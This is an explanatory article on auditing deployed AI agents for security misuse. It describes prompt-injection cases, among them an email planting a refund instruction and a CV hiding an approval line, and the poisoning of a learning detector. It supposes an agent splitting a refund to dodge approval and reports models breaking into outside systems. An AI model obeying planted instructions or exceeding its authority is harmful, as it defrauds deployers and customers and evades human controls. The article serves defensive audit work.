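# Auditing deployed AI systems against security misuse

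## What security misuse is and what an audit can say about it

Security misuse is the use of a deployed AI system to cause digital harm, such as data theft, fraudulent payments or break-ins. It can happen when an outsider hijacks the system, when an authorised user wants to harm others, or when the system itself exceeds its authority. An independent auditor examines the evidence that an organisation can prevent such harm or catch it in time, and assesses that evidence against stated criteria. This practice draws on the older fields of financial auditing and computer security testing.

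The subject became pressing as organisations moved from chatbots to AI agents, which use tools to take actions such as sending email or changing records. In May 2026 CISA (2026), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and five partner agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain published joint guidance on adopting agents. They warned of privilege escalation (a system gaining more access than anyone meant it to have), behaviour that nobody designed, and gaps in accountability. As quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the agencies conclude that these risks become "increasingly difficult to predict, observe, and contain" as agents gain authority. Gartner's *The Biggest AI Audit Risk Is What You Can't See* (2026) reports that 83% of audit leaders consider AI governance a priority for 2026, while 34% feel confident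 that they can address it.

A hypothetical retailer with 2,000 staff runs two AI agents. The support agent reads customer email, looks up accounts and issues refunds. It can issue refunds of up to $200 on its own, but a member of staff must approve larger ones. The security agent sorts alerts from the company's network and can disconnect laptops and servers. Both agents have permission to act on the retailer's systems, and both read text that strangers can influence. The retailer is the deployer, the organisation that uses a system in its own operations. The provider is the company that builds or supplies the model or application.

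### The system is the thing to audit

A deployed AI system is a model in real use, together with the software, data, tools, permissions and people around it. The retailer's support agent consists of a language model, a mailbox connection, a customer database, a refund tool, the $200 rule, an approval screen and the clerk who uses it. TechInformed, a trade news site, gives a similar description in its account of the joint guidance, listing language models alongside external tools, data sources, memory and planning workflows. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) add the hosting environment and protective filters to the parts whose failures a system inherits. They treat agency as a matter of degree. A procurement agent that matches invoices and raises exceptions without approval in between is highly agentic. A program that scores applications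 for a human to decide is barely agentic, and they think an ordinary model audit is enough. The support agent is closer to the procurement agent for refunds below $200 and to the scoring program for refunds above that.

An audit needs to cover the system around the model, because a well-behaved model can be part of a system that behaves badly. In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave three current models the tools of a simulated online shop. They tested each model in 100 situations where a person had to approve or reject an action, running every situation once with each decision. Across the 300 rejections, no model carried out the refused action. On its own, this result might suggest that human approval is a sound control, which in auditing means a measure that prevents, detects or corrects a harm.

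The researchers then ran a test without the models. They replayed publicly shared workflows for n8n, a tool that chains software steps together, and intercepted whatever the workflows tried to send. Of the 59 workflows that allowed a fair comparison, four performed the protected action after the reviewer's answer was "Reject". Three of these never checked the answer. One sent a customer a reply, another queued a video for production and the third published a social media post. The fourth workflow followed its rejection branch, but that branch set the status field to "Approved".

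The software that connects a model to its tools can also fail. Deng and colleagues used a framework called Agno to approve a bank transfer on condition that a minimum reserve stayed in the account. Another payment then broke the condition, but the transfer still went ahead in all four such runs with each model. The researchers chose their cases for risk, so four in 59 does not estimate how many approval buttons in general do nothing. But the result shows that testing the model cannot establish whether the button works.

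*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls this mistake the abstraction error, which means drawing a wrong conclusion by treating a part as if it were the whole. The paper covers developers of the most advanced models, not deployers, but much of its argument also applies to a retailer. Safe components can make an unsafe system. For example, a model that refuses a harmful request in a chat window can still contribute to harm when software chains many of its tool calls together. The system also changes whenever somebody enables a tool, relaxes a filter or adds a data source, even if the model stays the same. The error can also lead an auditor who looks only at the model to fail a system that deserves to pass, since tight controls may keep a worrying model harmless.

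*Auditable Agents* (2026) argues that once an agent can affect the outside world, its failures are system problems, which evaluation before deployment cannot cover on its own. Someone must be able to reconstruct afterwards what the agent did, check it against policy and trace it to a responsible component. According to the paper, nobody can do this with confidence in most systems deployed today.

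### Three routes to harm

An outsider can hijack the retailer's system by writing to it. For example, a customer's email contains, below an ordinary complaint, a line telling the support agent to send $190 to a different card, and the agent sends it. In this attack, called prompt injection, an AI system follows instructions planted in content it reads as if its operator had given them. Outsiders also steal credentials. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report by the maker of the Claude models, describes criminals who stole a victim's API keys, the codes that give software access to an AI model. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. An outsider can also tamper with a component that the retailer then installs, such as a software library that the support agent loads.

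A permitted user with a genuine account can use the system to attack other people. A member of the retailer's security staff, for example, might use the security agent to look for weaknesses in a former employer's network. Anthropic also reports on a more alarming, professional case, an espionage operation whose AI workflows checked whether security products had detected its malicious software and, if so, rebuilt the software until they no longer did. Much of the defence against such users lies with the provider's safeguards, the controls that stop users from getting harmful help from a model. These include refusal training, request filters and account bans. A thief with a stolen key can look exactly like a paying customer to the provider, so a hijacking and a customer's own misuse may leave much the same trace.

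The system can also exceed its authority while pursuing a legitimately assigned task. Suppose a manager tells the support agent to clear the backlog by Friday, and it settles a $350 claim as two refunds of $175, neither of which needs approval. The control has failed even though there is no attacker. Real systems have gone much further. In September 2026, Anthropic described four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems while attempting security exercises.

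A control against one kind of misuse may do nothing about another. For example, a detector for planted instructions will not flag an agent that splits refunds, and a $200 limit will not stop an employee with a grudge.

### Why prompt injection is not an ordinary flaw

Most software flaws are mistakes that somebody can correct. The classic comparison is SQL injection, named after the language of database queries. If a website pastes a visitor's text straight into a query, the visitor can type SQL and the database will run it. The remedy is the parameterised query, which fixes the structure of the query before inserting the visitor's text, so the database cannot treat that text as a command.

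David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warns security professionals not to expect a cure like the one for SQL injection. In the post's example, a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden a line telling the model to approve it. The recruiter's instruction and the CV reach the model as one run of tokens (the fragments in which a language model processes text), and the model uses them all to predict the next token. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) attributes the difference to SQL's formal grammar, which lets a program tell code from data. Natural language has no such grammar, and training teaches models to follow instructions wherever they appear.

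Developers can make attacks harder by marking outside text as data, training the model to put the operator's instructions first, or running a detector over incoming mail. David C is wary of lists of forbidden phrases, since an attacker can reword a sentence endlessly, and of any product whose seller promises to "stop" prompt injection.

There are also proofs, and their conditions matter to an auditor. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention is impossible in models that represent instructions and data in one shared space with no enforced separation. The argument has three parts:

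- A shared representation does not allow anyone to recover reliably where a piece of text came from.
- Untrusted text enters the very computation that steers the model's output.
- Finite training cannot guarantee the same behaviour across the unlimited ways of phrasing one thing.

A model with a different architecture might escape the result, and the paper urges developers to build one.

*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves a limit on filters that rewrite a prompt before the model receives it. If a filter leaves every safe prompt unchanged and treats similar prompts similarly, and the space of prompts has no gaps, then some unsafe output survives. Because the filter changes none of the safe prompts near the border with the unsafe ones, it cannot change a prompt on the border either, and it can change prompts just beyond the border only slightly. The theorem does not cover filters that may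 reject a prompt outright, so it does not prove that every filter on the market must fail.

If nobody can keep hostile instructions out of the text, defenders have to limit what the system can do after reading them. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", a privileged assistant that an outsider may always be able to trick into using its privileges for the outsider's benefit. The worst case is then whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the system's tools. The post repeats a rule of thumb from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. Under that rule, the support agent should be able to do only what the customer could do while it reads the customer's email. The agent's power to refund $200 on its own breaks the rule, and the retailer has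 in effect decided to accept the risk.

Claims about permissions, unlike claims about the model's judgement, can sometimes be proved. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof that if an agent permanently loses the tools an injection could exploit as soon as it first reads untrusted content, an injection can cause only leaks that a reference agent could reproduce. The guarantee excludes, among other things, tools whose reply depends on the call. The retailer's account lookup seems to be such a tool, because it returns whichever account the agent asks for. If a supplier cites this proof, an auditor would need to check that its conditions hold before giving it any weight.

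### Audits, tests and certificates

People use several words interchangeably for checking an AI system. Brundage and colleagues define "evaluation" as any activity that measures or characterises a system or the organisation that runs it, and reserve "audit" for a systematic examination of evidence by a qualified party.

| Term | Meaning | At the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Measurement of a system's properties | Staff measure how often the support agent finds the right account |
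| Red-team test | An authorised attack to find weaknesses | Hired testers send hostile emails and count the refunds they obtain |
| Audit | Independent examination of evidence against stated criteria, ending in a conclusion | An auditor checks a year of refunds against the approval policy |
| Certification | A formal statement that a product or organisation met a standard | The agent's supplier shows a certificate for its security management |
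| Assurance | Justified confidence in a claim about a system | The board has good grounds to believe that losses from hijacked refunds stay small |

Evaluations and red-team tests supply evidence, but an audit also needs criteria, meaning the standard, law or policy against which the auditor judges that evidence. If testers obtain three refunds in 500 attempts, the auditor still needs a criterion to decide whether three is acceptable. Even a well-run process may not produce a useful answer. Ghanem and Al-Bander, who propose a scale for grading auditors' independence, point out that a badly designed audit with a top grade yields findings that are well attested but irrelevant.

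Auditors ask separately whether a control is designed well and whether it operates as designed. The distinction comes from financial auditing, where the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditors of US listed companies. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, a control has design effectiveness if it would meet its objective when people with the right authority and competence operate it as prescribed. It has operating effectiveness if such people do operate it as designed. The refund rule, which requires approval above $200, fails on design if the agent can split claims, or if a hundred hijacked refunds of $190 can go out in one night, a loss of $19,000 without a single approval. Its operating effectiveness depends on whether every refund above $200 last year had a genuine approval before the money left, which auditors can establish only from records and tests covering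 the year.

The standard ranks the ways of testing a control, from weakest to strongest: asking people, watching them, inspecting documents, and performing the control again oneself. Asking alone is never sufficient evidence that a control works. The n8n workflows show that this ranking suits AI systems well. All four faulty workflows passed a check that the source contained an approval gate, so an auditor with a diagram and a checklist would have approved them. Choosing Reject and watching what happened exposed the faults.

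Those four had design flaws, although their designs looked sound on paper. Deng and colleagues also found a fault that appears only in operation. After certain pauses, the CrewAI framework kept the approval record but did not resume the approved step, and 336 of 672 approved actions never took place. Anyone who read only the approval records would have missed this fault.

### What reasonable assurance means

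No auditor can conclude that misuse of the support agent is impossible. Controls reduce the risk of prompt injection but do not remove it, and a limited number of trials cannot show that the risk is zero. Deng and colleagues saw no refused action in 100 trials of each model, yet the upper bound they calculate for each is 3.7%. At that rate, a retailer that rejects 1,000 refunds a year would still pay 37 of them. The rate in practice could be higher, because attackers do not choose their emails at random and will reuse any wording that works.

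An unaltered record can still be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander distinguish a record's integrity (whether anyone could have altered it) from its coverage (what it records). They cite a survey of 3,413 web addresses in which 82 were excluded because the reading might have been incomplete; 74 of those readings had stopped at exactly the instrument's size limit. A digital fingerprint of such a reading is genuine, but it is evidence about only the first part of the page. Similarly, a tamper-proof log of the support agent's refunds omits any refunds made through a tool that does not write to the log.

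Systems also change after an audit. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and want findings to state the conditions under which they hold and to lapse when those conditions fail. Audits can also miss behaviour that nobody expected. Anthropic writes that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us" of the misconduct behind its models' break-ins.

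Financial auditors have long offered reasonable assurance rather than certainty. The PCAOB's *AS 1000* (2024) defines this as "not absolute assurance, but a high level of assurance". Auditors reach it by gathering enough good evidence, with due care and scepticism, to reduce the risk of a wrong opinion to an appropriately low level. Under *AS 2201*, a control does not have to work every time to count as effective.

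For the retailer, this changes which claims are worth auditing. Evidence can support or refute the claim that "between January and June, in the configuration described, no refund above $200 left without approval from an authorised person", but no one can establish that "nobody can hijack the support agent". A limit that does not depend on the model is better still. If the payment software caps the total it releases through the agent each day, the auditor can test that software in the ordinary way, and the result holds whatever an attacker makes the model do.

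The borrowed phrase can mislead. Financial auditors have long-established criteria for what counts as a material error, but auditors of AI agents mostly do not. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels for frontier developers, partly to show how much a given audit leaves untested. They also describe an "expectations gap" between what the public believes an audit guarantees and the narrower job that auditors do. A customer who reads "independently audited" on the retailer's website will probably take it to mean "safe", when the auditor meant only that, on the evidence examined, certain controls worked over a certain period. The retailer's management is responsible for the remaining risk. David C advises anyone whose security cannot tolerate that risk that this may not be a good use for a language model.

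## How protecting AI systems differs from using AI for defence

"AI security" means something different for each of the retailer's agents. For the support agent, it means stopping attackers from turning the agent against the company and its customers. For the security agent, it usually means how well the agent catches attackers elsewhere on the network. A supplier advertising "AI security" could mean either, and evidence for one may be useless for assessing the other.

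The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government body that writes technical guidance, separates the two meanings in a preliminary draft from December 2025. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, apply NIST's voluntary Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 to AI. They divide the work into three areas:

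- **Secure** means protecting the AI systems an organisation uses, along with the data, suppliers and infrastructure behind them. The retailer's support agent belongs here.
- **Defend** means using AI for security work, such as sorting alerts, spotting odd behaviour, and suggesting or taking action during an attack. This is the security agent's job.
- **Thwart** means preparing for attackers who use AI themselves. For example, a refund clerk might get a call in a convincing copy of the finance director's voice.

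Secure needs separate attention because AI systems are harder to predict and diagnose than most software. Megas and colleagues add that some weaknesses are inherent in a model or its training data, so an organisation may find one and still struggle to fix it. Thwart matters even to a company that uses no AI, because AI lets attackers work faster, on a larger scale and with less skill, and agents can already carry out several phases of an intrusion themselves. Barbara Cuthill, who co-wrote the draft, said in NIST's announcement that "ultimately every organization will have to deal with all three."

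### How the draft applies the framework

The Cybersecurity Framework divides security work into six functions. Govern covers policy and responsibility, Identify covers knowing one's systems and risks, and Protect covers safeguards. Detect means finding attacks, Respond means acting on them, and Recover means restoring what they damaged. The framework breaks these functions down into 106 narrower outcomes, called subcategories, such as keeping an inventory of software.

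For each outcome, Megas and colleagues give sample considerations and a proposed priority in each of the three areas. A 1 marks a high priority, which an organisation should typically address immediately if it has the resources. A 2 is moderate and comes next. A 3 is "foundational", which means generally important but less urgent. They call the ratings subjective and expect organisations to adjust them. Where they found nothing specific to AI, they write "standard cybersecurity practices apply".

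The same outcome can require quite different work in each area. One outcome under Govern is that people know and accept their security responsibilities. For Secure, rated 3, an organisation decides who is accountable for the actions of autonomous systems. For Defend, rated 1, it assigns responsibility for defensive actions such as automated blocking. For Thwart, rated 2, it gives people the job of strengthening its defences. The retailer would therefore decide who is accountable for a bad refund, who is accountable if the security agent cuts off the tills on a Saturday, and who prepares the clerks for forged calls. The ratings are debatable here. The support agent can pay hundreds of refunds in a night without approval, so a rating of 3 is a poor reason not to name someone accountable for it.

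Logging, an outcome under Protect, has a rating of 1 in all three areas, but each area calls for different records or a different use of them:

- For Secure, the organisation needs to log details that ordinary software lacks, such as the settings in force while the model ran.
- For Defend, it can use AI to scan logs for anomalies, but people should confirm the findings. The logs should show each request, each response and whether the response matched policy.
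- For Thwart, it needs continuous logging and monitoring to notice new patterns of attack.

A retailer that tells its auditor it keeps logs may have excellent network records but be unable to show which settings its AI support agent was using when it paid a disputed refund.

Finding the root cause of an incident, under Respond, also has a 1 for each of Secure, Defend and Thwart. Suppose customer records leak from the retailer. Under Secure, investigators may need new expertise to discover whether someone manipulated the support agent with hostile input. Under Defend, they examine the security agent's logs to learn why it closed the relevant alert. Under Thwart, they look for signs that the intruder used AI. A team that completes only one of these investigations could miss a cause that another would have found.

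### Secure and Defend side by side

An auditor who confuses Secure with Defend is likely to interview the wrong people and collect the wrong evidence. Megas and colleagues let organisations choose their own owners, so this table lists the owners a company like the retailer would usually name.

| | Secure: protecting an AI system | Defend: using AI to protect the organisation |
|---|---|---|
| What is protected | The AI system, its data, credentials and tools, and the people it could harm | Laptops, servers, accounts and data across the organisation |
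| Adversary | Someone trying to steer, poison or steal from the AI system | An intruder anywhere on the network, who may not know that AI is watching |
| Usual owner | The department that uses the system, such as customer service, with help from security staff | The head of security operations |
| Typical failure | The system obeys a planted instruction or leaks data | The system misses an attack or disconnects a healthy machine |
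| Useful measure | Attack success rate, the share of test attacks that achieve the attacker's goal | Precision, recall and the rate at which people override the system |
| Evidence an auditor wants | Lists of permissions, results of attack tests, records of changes to the model, prompts and tools | Results on alerts with known answers, override records, reviews of missed attacks |

Precision is the share of flagged alerts that are real attacks. Recall is the share of real attacks that the system flags. Suppose the retailer's network produces 1,000 alerts in a week, 20 of them from real attacks. The security agent flags 50 alerts, and 15 are real, so its precision is 30% and its recall is 75%. A rival product flags eight alerts, and six are real, so its precision is 75% and its recall is 30%.

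The F1 score, a common measure that combines precision and recall, is 0.43 for both products, but the retailer's agent misses five attacks and raises 35 false alarms, while the rival misses 14 and raises two. The retailer has to decide whether catching nine more attacks is worth 33 more false alarms. Accuracy is an even worse guide, since a program that dismissed every alert would be right 98% of the time. Megas and colleagues warn about both measures and advise organisations to choose metrics that fit their goals.

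Override rates are harder to interpret. If analysts often reverse the agent's decisions, it is probably making mistakes. If they rarely do, the agent may be good, or the analysts may have stopped checking. An auditor can find out which by having an analyst review a sample of the accepted cases without seeing the agent's answers.

### Why the security agent needs two audits

The security agent belongs in both columns of the table. To sort alerts, it has to read emails, file names and log entries, some of which attackers write. For instance, a log may record the username typed in a failed login, so a stranger without an account can write text that the agent will read. The agent can also disconnect machines. If an attacker hijacks it, it might dismiss the alerts that the attacker sets off, or disconnect the retailer's payment servers and stop its sales.

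Britain's National Cyber Security Centre offers a rule of thumb that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. The rule is especially awkward here because the retailer bought the agent to read text written by intruders, and while reading it the agent would have only the intruder's privileges and so couldn't disconnect anything.

In several entries in the Defend column, Megas and colleagues recognise the danger. They advise organisations to treat each AI agent with the same precautions as a privileged user, and to stop malicious tools from posing as the organisation's own defence agents. They also advise staff to watch for unexpected file writes or calls to other software, which may be signs of manipulation. They recommend that any change an AI system makes to the network first be approved by a person or checked against policy. The retailer's management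 would need to decide how much the agent may decide alone.

The draft also describes a slower attack on a detector that keeps learning from daily activity. An attacker works out how to trigger the alarm without disrupting the network, then does so repeatedly. Over time, the model may learn to treat this behaviour as a false alarm and stop reporting it, so the attacker can later use the same behaviour in a real attack. Megas and colleagues suggest forbidding this kind of continuous learning or validating the data used for it. The attack is especially difficult for an auditor because the retailer's false alarms would fall every month while it was under way, and the head of security might present the trend to the board as a success.

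For these reasons the agent needs two audits, and passing one is no evidence that it would pass the other. One examines the agent as a target, to find out whether an attacker can steer it and how much damage would follow. The other examines it as a defence, to find out whether it catches attacks without disrupting the business.

If testers send the agent 500 hostile messages and none changes its decisions, it has resisted those attacks but may still miss most real intrusions. A program that ignored all input would get the same perfect score and detect nothing. If the agent instead correctly flags 19 of 20 real attacks from last year's alerts, its recall is 95%, but those attackers were trying to get past human analysts and older software. If none of them tried to talk an AI agent out of raising an alert, the result doesn't show how the agent would respond to someone who did.

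A test of recall, the share of attacks that a defensive AI detects, covers only part of the AI's own security. If an attacker talks the agent out of raising an alert, the result is a missed attack, so a sufficiently realistic test should catch that weakness. A good test should therefore include attackers who know that the AI is there. But recall accounts only for missed attacks, so it would not reveal that a hijacked agent can disconnect healthy servers or leak the logs it reads, or that it holds an administrator's password it never needed.

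One team with the right skills could do both audits together, using the same inventory, change records and logs, so having two audits need not double the cost. The auditor has to keep the criteria and conclusions of each audit separate.

Fixing a problem found in one audit can also create a problem for the other. If the retailer strips free text out of its logs before the agent reads them, it closes a route for planted instructions but also discards clues that the agent needs. If a person must approve every disconnection, a hijacked agent can do less harm, but an intruder who arrives at 3 a.m. stays connected until somebody wakes up and approves the disconnection. Megas and colleagues repeatedly stress, under Thwart, that defenders need to respond faster because of the speed of AI-enabled attacks. The retailer should therefore repeat the tests from both audits after any substantial fix.

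### Objections to the draft and where it stands now

NIST held a workshop on the draft in January 2026. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) lists governance, the profile's stability over time and the need for a consistent taxonomy among the main themes. Participants supported the project, and most of their criticism was about what the next draft should contain.

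Workshop participants described governance committees drawn from several disciplines and new posts such as chief AI officer. According to NIST's own account, they had not settled how to handle accountability for the security outcomes of AI. For now, they regarded a human in the loop as the standard way to provide it, meaning that a person reviews or approves what the AI does. In workflow tests by Deng and colleagues, however, some software went ahead after the reviewer had chosen "Reject", so an auditor should treat an approver on the organisation chart as weak evidence of human control.

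Participants wanted a taxonomy that organisations in every industry could share, and thought the draft was on track to provide one. The draft deliberately leaves "AI" undefined and covers everything from old rule-based expert systems to language-model agents. That is sensible for general guidance but inconvenient for an audit. The retailer's ten-year-old spam filter may count as AI, so the auditor and the retailer have to agree in advance which systems are in scope.

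Participants asked NIST to avoid overly specific guidelines, which would soon be out of date, but they also wanted use cases and more examples involving agents. NIST probably cannot fully satisfy both requests. General advice stays current for longer, but an auditor cannot easily use it to pass or fail anyone.

NIST received more than 1,400 comments through the workshop and the public consultation. Its *Discussion Essay* (2026), written for a working session in April, summarises complaints that the priority ratings were unclear. Commenters asked how NIST had chosen the ratings and what it means when one outcome has different ratings. For example, keeping software maintained is rated 3 under Secure and Defend but 1 under Thwart, because attackers with AI may target neglected code.

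NIST would prefer to drop the ratings altogether. Priorities differ between sectors and may soon be out of date, and a low rating could make it harder for a security team to get money for something its organisation badly needs. These are good reasons, but small organisations would lose a ready-made list of what to do first, and workshop participants had asked for practical help for them.

Some commenters also criticised the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply" because they thought it could hide the places where AI changes the risk, such as attacks through prompts. NIST defends the underlying idea by arguing that, for example, encrypting a model's stored weights (the numbers that training produces) is no different from encrypting other stored data. It would prefer the wording "No AI-specific cybersecurity program considerations were identified", which sounds more modest. But its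 preferred definition of the new phrase still includes the claim that the existing security programme is sufficient for AI systems. An auditor should test that claim at the retailer before relying on it.

All of these changes were proposals. NIST had planned to publish the next version, the initial public draft, during 2026. After two more working sessions in May 2026, the project's status was still "Reviewing Comments". NIST had renamed it the *Cyber SI Profile*, with SI standing for "Super Intelligence", but it still covers ordinary generative models and the same three areas. The retailer can already use the 2025 draft as a list of questions for its two agents. It should not advertise compliance with the draft, because the text is preliminary and NIST has proposed deleting its ratings. It will need firmer audit criteria from elsewhere, possibly including the more detailed control overlays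 for AI that NIST is developing separately.

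## Listing the AI systems and naming who answers for each

An organisation cannot protect or audit an AI system it does not know it has. The retailer's managers know about the support agent and the security agent because they chose to buy both. They may not know that someone in marketing pastes customer complaints into a free chatbot, or that the company's video-call software began summarising meetings after an update. An AI inventory is a list of all the organisation's AI systems, with a named owner for each. An auditor uses it to decide what to audit and whom to interview.

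### Finding the systems

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is an industry project that publishes guidance on securing AI. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) recommends looking for AI tools in network traffic and in each department's spending. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026), from a non-profit that writes security guidance, adds tools that employees bought themselves. No single search finds everything, so the retailer should run several:

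1. Finance staff search a year of invoices, card statements and expense claims for AI suppliers. This finds paid tools, even a $20 subscription that somebody claimed as "software", but misses free ones.
2. The security team lists connections from company devices to known AI services. This finds free tools on office computers but misses those on personal phones.
3. IT staff export the list of outside applications that employees have connected to their work accounts. Clicking "sign in with your work account" can give a tool lasting permission to read someone's mail or files, so these grants deserve attention first.
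4. Purchasing staff ask every existing software supplier which AI features its product contains, which are on by default, and what they can read or do. An AI feature inside bought software may produce no new invoice, and its traffic may go to an address the company already trusts.
5. Managers ask their teams what they use, and promise not to punish anyone who answers honestly.

The retailer can estimate how many tools it has missed by comparing two searches. Suppose the spending search finds 12 tools and the network search finds 10, with eight on both lists, so the retailer knows of 14. The network search found eight of the 12 paid tools, or two-thirds. If it found the same share of all tools, there are 15 in total, one more than the retailer knows of. This estimate is probably too low, because neither search finds free tools on personal phones.

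The inventory should also include unapproved tools, often called shadow AI, and note their status. Blocking them all may lead employees to use them on personal phones instead. CoSAI recommends deciding in advance when a tool counts as a company system that needs full governance, based on how much people use it, how sensitive the data is and how far the business depends on it. An employee who polishes a few paragraphs a week with a chatbot can follow a general policy, but a chatbot that a whole department uses to draft replies to customers needs an owner.

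An auditor should pick 30 payments to AI suppliers and look for each one in the inventory to check whether it is complete. The auditor should also compare some of the entries with the live settings to see whether they are accurate.

### What each entry records

These are the retailer's entries for its two agents:

| | Support agent | Security agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Answer customer email and issue refunds | Sort network alerts and isolate suspect machines |
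| Owner | Head of customer service | Head of security operations |
| Model and version | Rented language model, fixed at a named version | Supplier's own model, which the supplier updates without asking |
| Data it reads | Customer email, accounts, orders | Alerts, logs, file names, suspicious emails |
| Tools | Account lookup, refunds, email replies | Alert queue, network disconnection |
| Permissions | Opens any customer account; refunds up to $200 without approval | Closes any alert; disconnects any laptop or server |
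| Supplier | A software company that builds on another company's model | A security software company |
| Worst plausible misuse | Hostile emails extract refunds or customer records overnight | An intruder has alerts dismissed or the payment servers disconnected |

The permissions should come from the system's settings, because an owner may remember what the agent was supposed to have rather than what it actually has. The version matters because a test of last spring's model is weak evidence about this autumn's model. The security agent's entry shows that the supplier can change the model without the retailer knowing, a problem that no test would show.

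The retailer should also ask each supplier for a bill of materials, which lists the models, data sources, software libraries and services inside a product, with their versions. If researchers announce a flaw in a library, the retailer can look up which agents use it. The Cloud Security Alliance advises customers to request this list when they buy a product and again after any major update.

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU regulation on technology risk, already requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep inventories of their technology. Under Article 8, in the text published by the Council of the European Union, they must list their information and technology assets, map how the critical ones are configured and connected, and update the inventory after every major change. The connections would matter at the retailer too. Its security agent can disconnect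 the server that runs the refund tool, so a fault in one agent can stop the other.

### Ranking by harm and reach

The ranking decides which system gets the most scrutiny. Harm means the worst plausible loss from one incident, and reach means how easily strangers can access the system. The support agent has the greater reach because anybody with an email address can write to it. A night of 100 hijacked refunds would cost $19,000. It is harder for strangers to get text to the security agent, but if the retailer takes $50,000 an hour on a Saturday, four hours without payment servers would put $200,000 of sales at risk.

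A common method is to score harm and reach from 1 to 3 and multiply the scores. If the security agent scores 3 for harm and 2 for reach, and the support agent scores 2 and 3, both get 6. The tie is misleading, because a 3 for harm may stand for ten times the loss of a 2. It is better for the retailer to rank by harm and use reach to break ties, because it can work out the worst case from the permissions but can only guess how often attackers will try.

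The security agent ranks first on these figures. The support agent could overtake it if a hijacker can use it to look up thousands of customer accounts in a night, since a leak that large might cost more than an afternoon of lost sales. The ranking isn't reliable until someone checks whether the lookup tool has an hourly limit.

### Who answers inside the company

The board decides how much risk the company will take. One senior manager, the accountable executive, answers to the board for all AI systems. At the retailer, this is the chief operating officer. Each system has an owner, who runs the department that benefits from it and can change how the department uses it. The security chief, often called the chief information security officer, sets the security rules and can refuse to let a system go live.

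CoSAI's main principle is that each activity should have exactly one accountable party, who answers for the result even if several people do the work. A committee makes a poor owner because each member can assume that another is following up. An IT department is also a doubtful owner for the support agent. It can keep the software running, but it has no authority over how customer service handles refunds.

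Many companies separate these duties into three lines. The first line is the people who run a system, such as the customer service department. The second line, usually risk and compliance staff, sets limits and checks that the first line keeps to them. The third line is internal audit, which examines both and reports to the board. DORA requires all but the very smallest financial firms to separate these functions under this model or a comparable one. In *Governance and organisation*, the Dutch financial markets regulator (AFM) expects firms to appoint sufficiently independent control and audit functions.

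The security chief acts as the second line for the support agent, checking a system that another department runs. But the chief cannot independently oversee the security agent, because its owner reports to the chief, who probably chose the product and may have asked the board to fund it. The retailer therefore has its risk manager oversee the security agent.

The retailer's responsibility table looks like this:

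| Task | Does the work | Answers for it | Checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the inventory complete | IT asset staff | Chief operating officer | Internal audit |
| Set the support agent's permissions | IT administrators | Head of customer service | Security chief |
| Set the security agent's permissions | Security engineers | Head of security operations | Risk manager |
| Test a new model before the support agent uses it | Security testers | Head of customer service | Risk manager |
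| Review suppliers' evidence and contracts | Purchasing and legal staff | Head of purchasing | Risk manager |
| Respond to a leak of customer records | Security and legal staff | Chief operating officer | Internal audit |

A real table should name people and their deputies, and somebody has to update it when people leave. An auditor can test the table quickly by phoning the people in the third column and asking what they answer for. The table fails if they don't know, for example if the head of customer service is surprised to hear about testing new models.

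### Who may accept a risk and who may stop a system

The retailer should have a written record that someone there accepted the risk of letting the support agent pay small refunds on its own. A useful record includes a description of the risk, the largest plausible loss, the evidence for that figure, who accepted the risk and when the acceptance expires.

Authority to accept risk should rise with the possible loss. Suppose the retailer's board lets a system owner accept losses of up to $10,000 per incident and the chief operating officer up to $100,000, and decides on anything larger itself. The head of customer service, who owns the refund agent, could not then accept the risk of losing $19,000 in a night. If the payment software capped the agent's refunds at $5,000 a day, the same manager could accept the remaining refund risk, so owners have a reason to want tighter limits. The security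 chief should advise on these decisions but should not sign them. If the security chief signed, customer service would get the savings from automatic refunds while someone else answered for the losses.

By contrast, the people on duty should have the authority to stop a system. If those 100 refunds leave at a steady rate over eight hours, waiting two hours for an executive to answer the phone costs $4,750, while a mistaken stop delays some replies to customers. Any duty manager or on-call analyst should therefore be able to stop the support agent without asking, but restarting it should require the agreement of its owner and the security chief.

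In CoSAI's sample table of interventions, a senior operator can pause an agent within a minute of a policy breach, and an incident commander can halt it within ten seconds of a safety violation. Only the security chief or another executive can order an emergency shutdown. Ten seconds is realistic only if the incident commander is watching, so a retailer whose agents run all night needs to staff that role at night or automate the halt. CoSAI also asks for evidence that the intervention mechanism works, including, for the most independent agents, a test of the shutdown switch every month or after each deployment.

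Shutting down the security agent is also risky, because an intruder might provoke a shutdown to work unobserved. The retailer should be able to remove the agent's power to disconnect machines while leaving its alerts running. Staff should stop either agent by cancelling its credentials, because a hijacked agent might not obey a typed instruction to stop.

### How responsibility disappears

CoSAI describes a prompt injection attack on a customer-facing chatbot that exposes personal data from a connected database. Typically, the model provider then blames the configuration, the cloud company blames its customer, and the application team blames the model's limits. Each may be partly right, so the dispute can last a long time without anyone fixing the problem.

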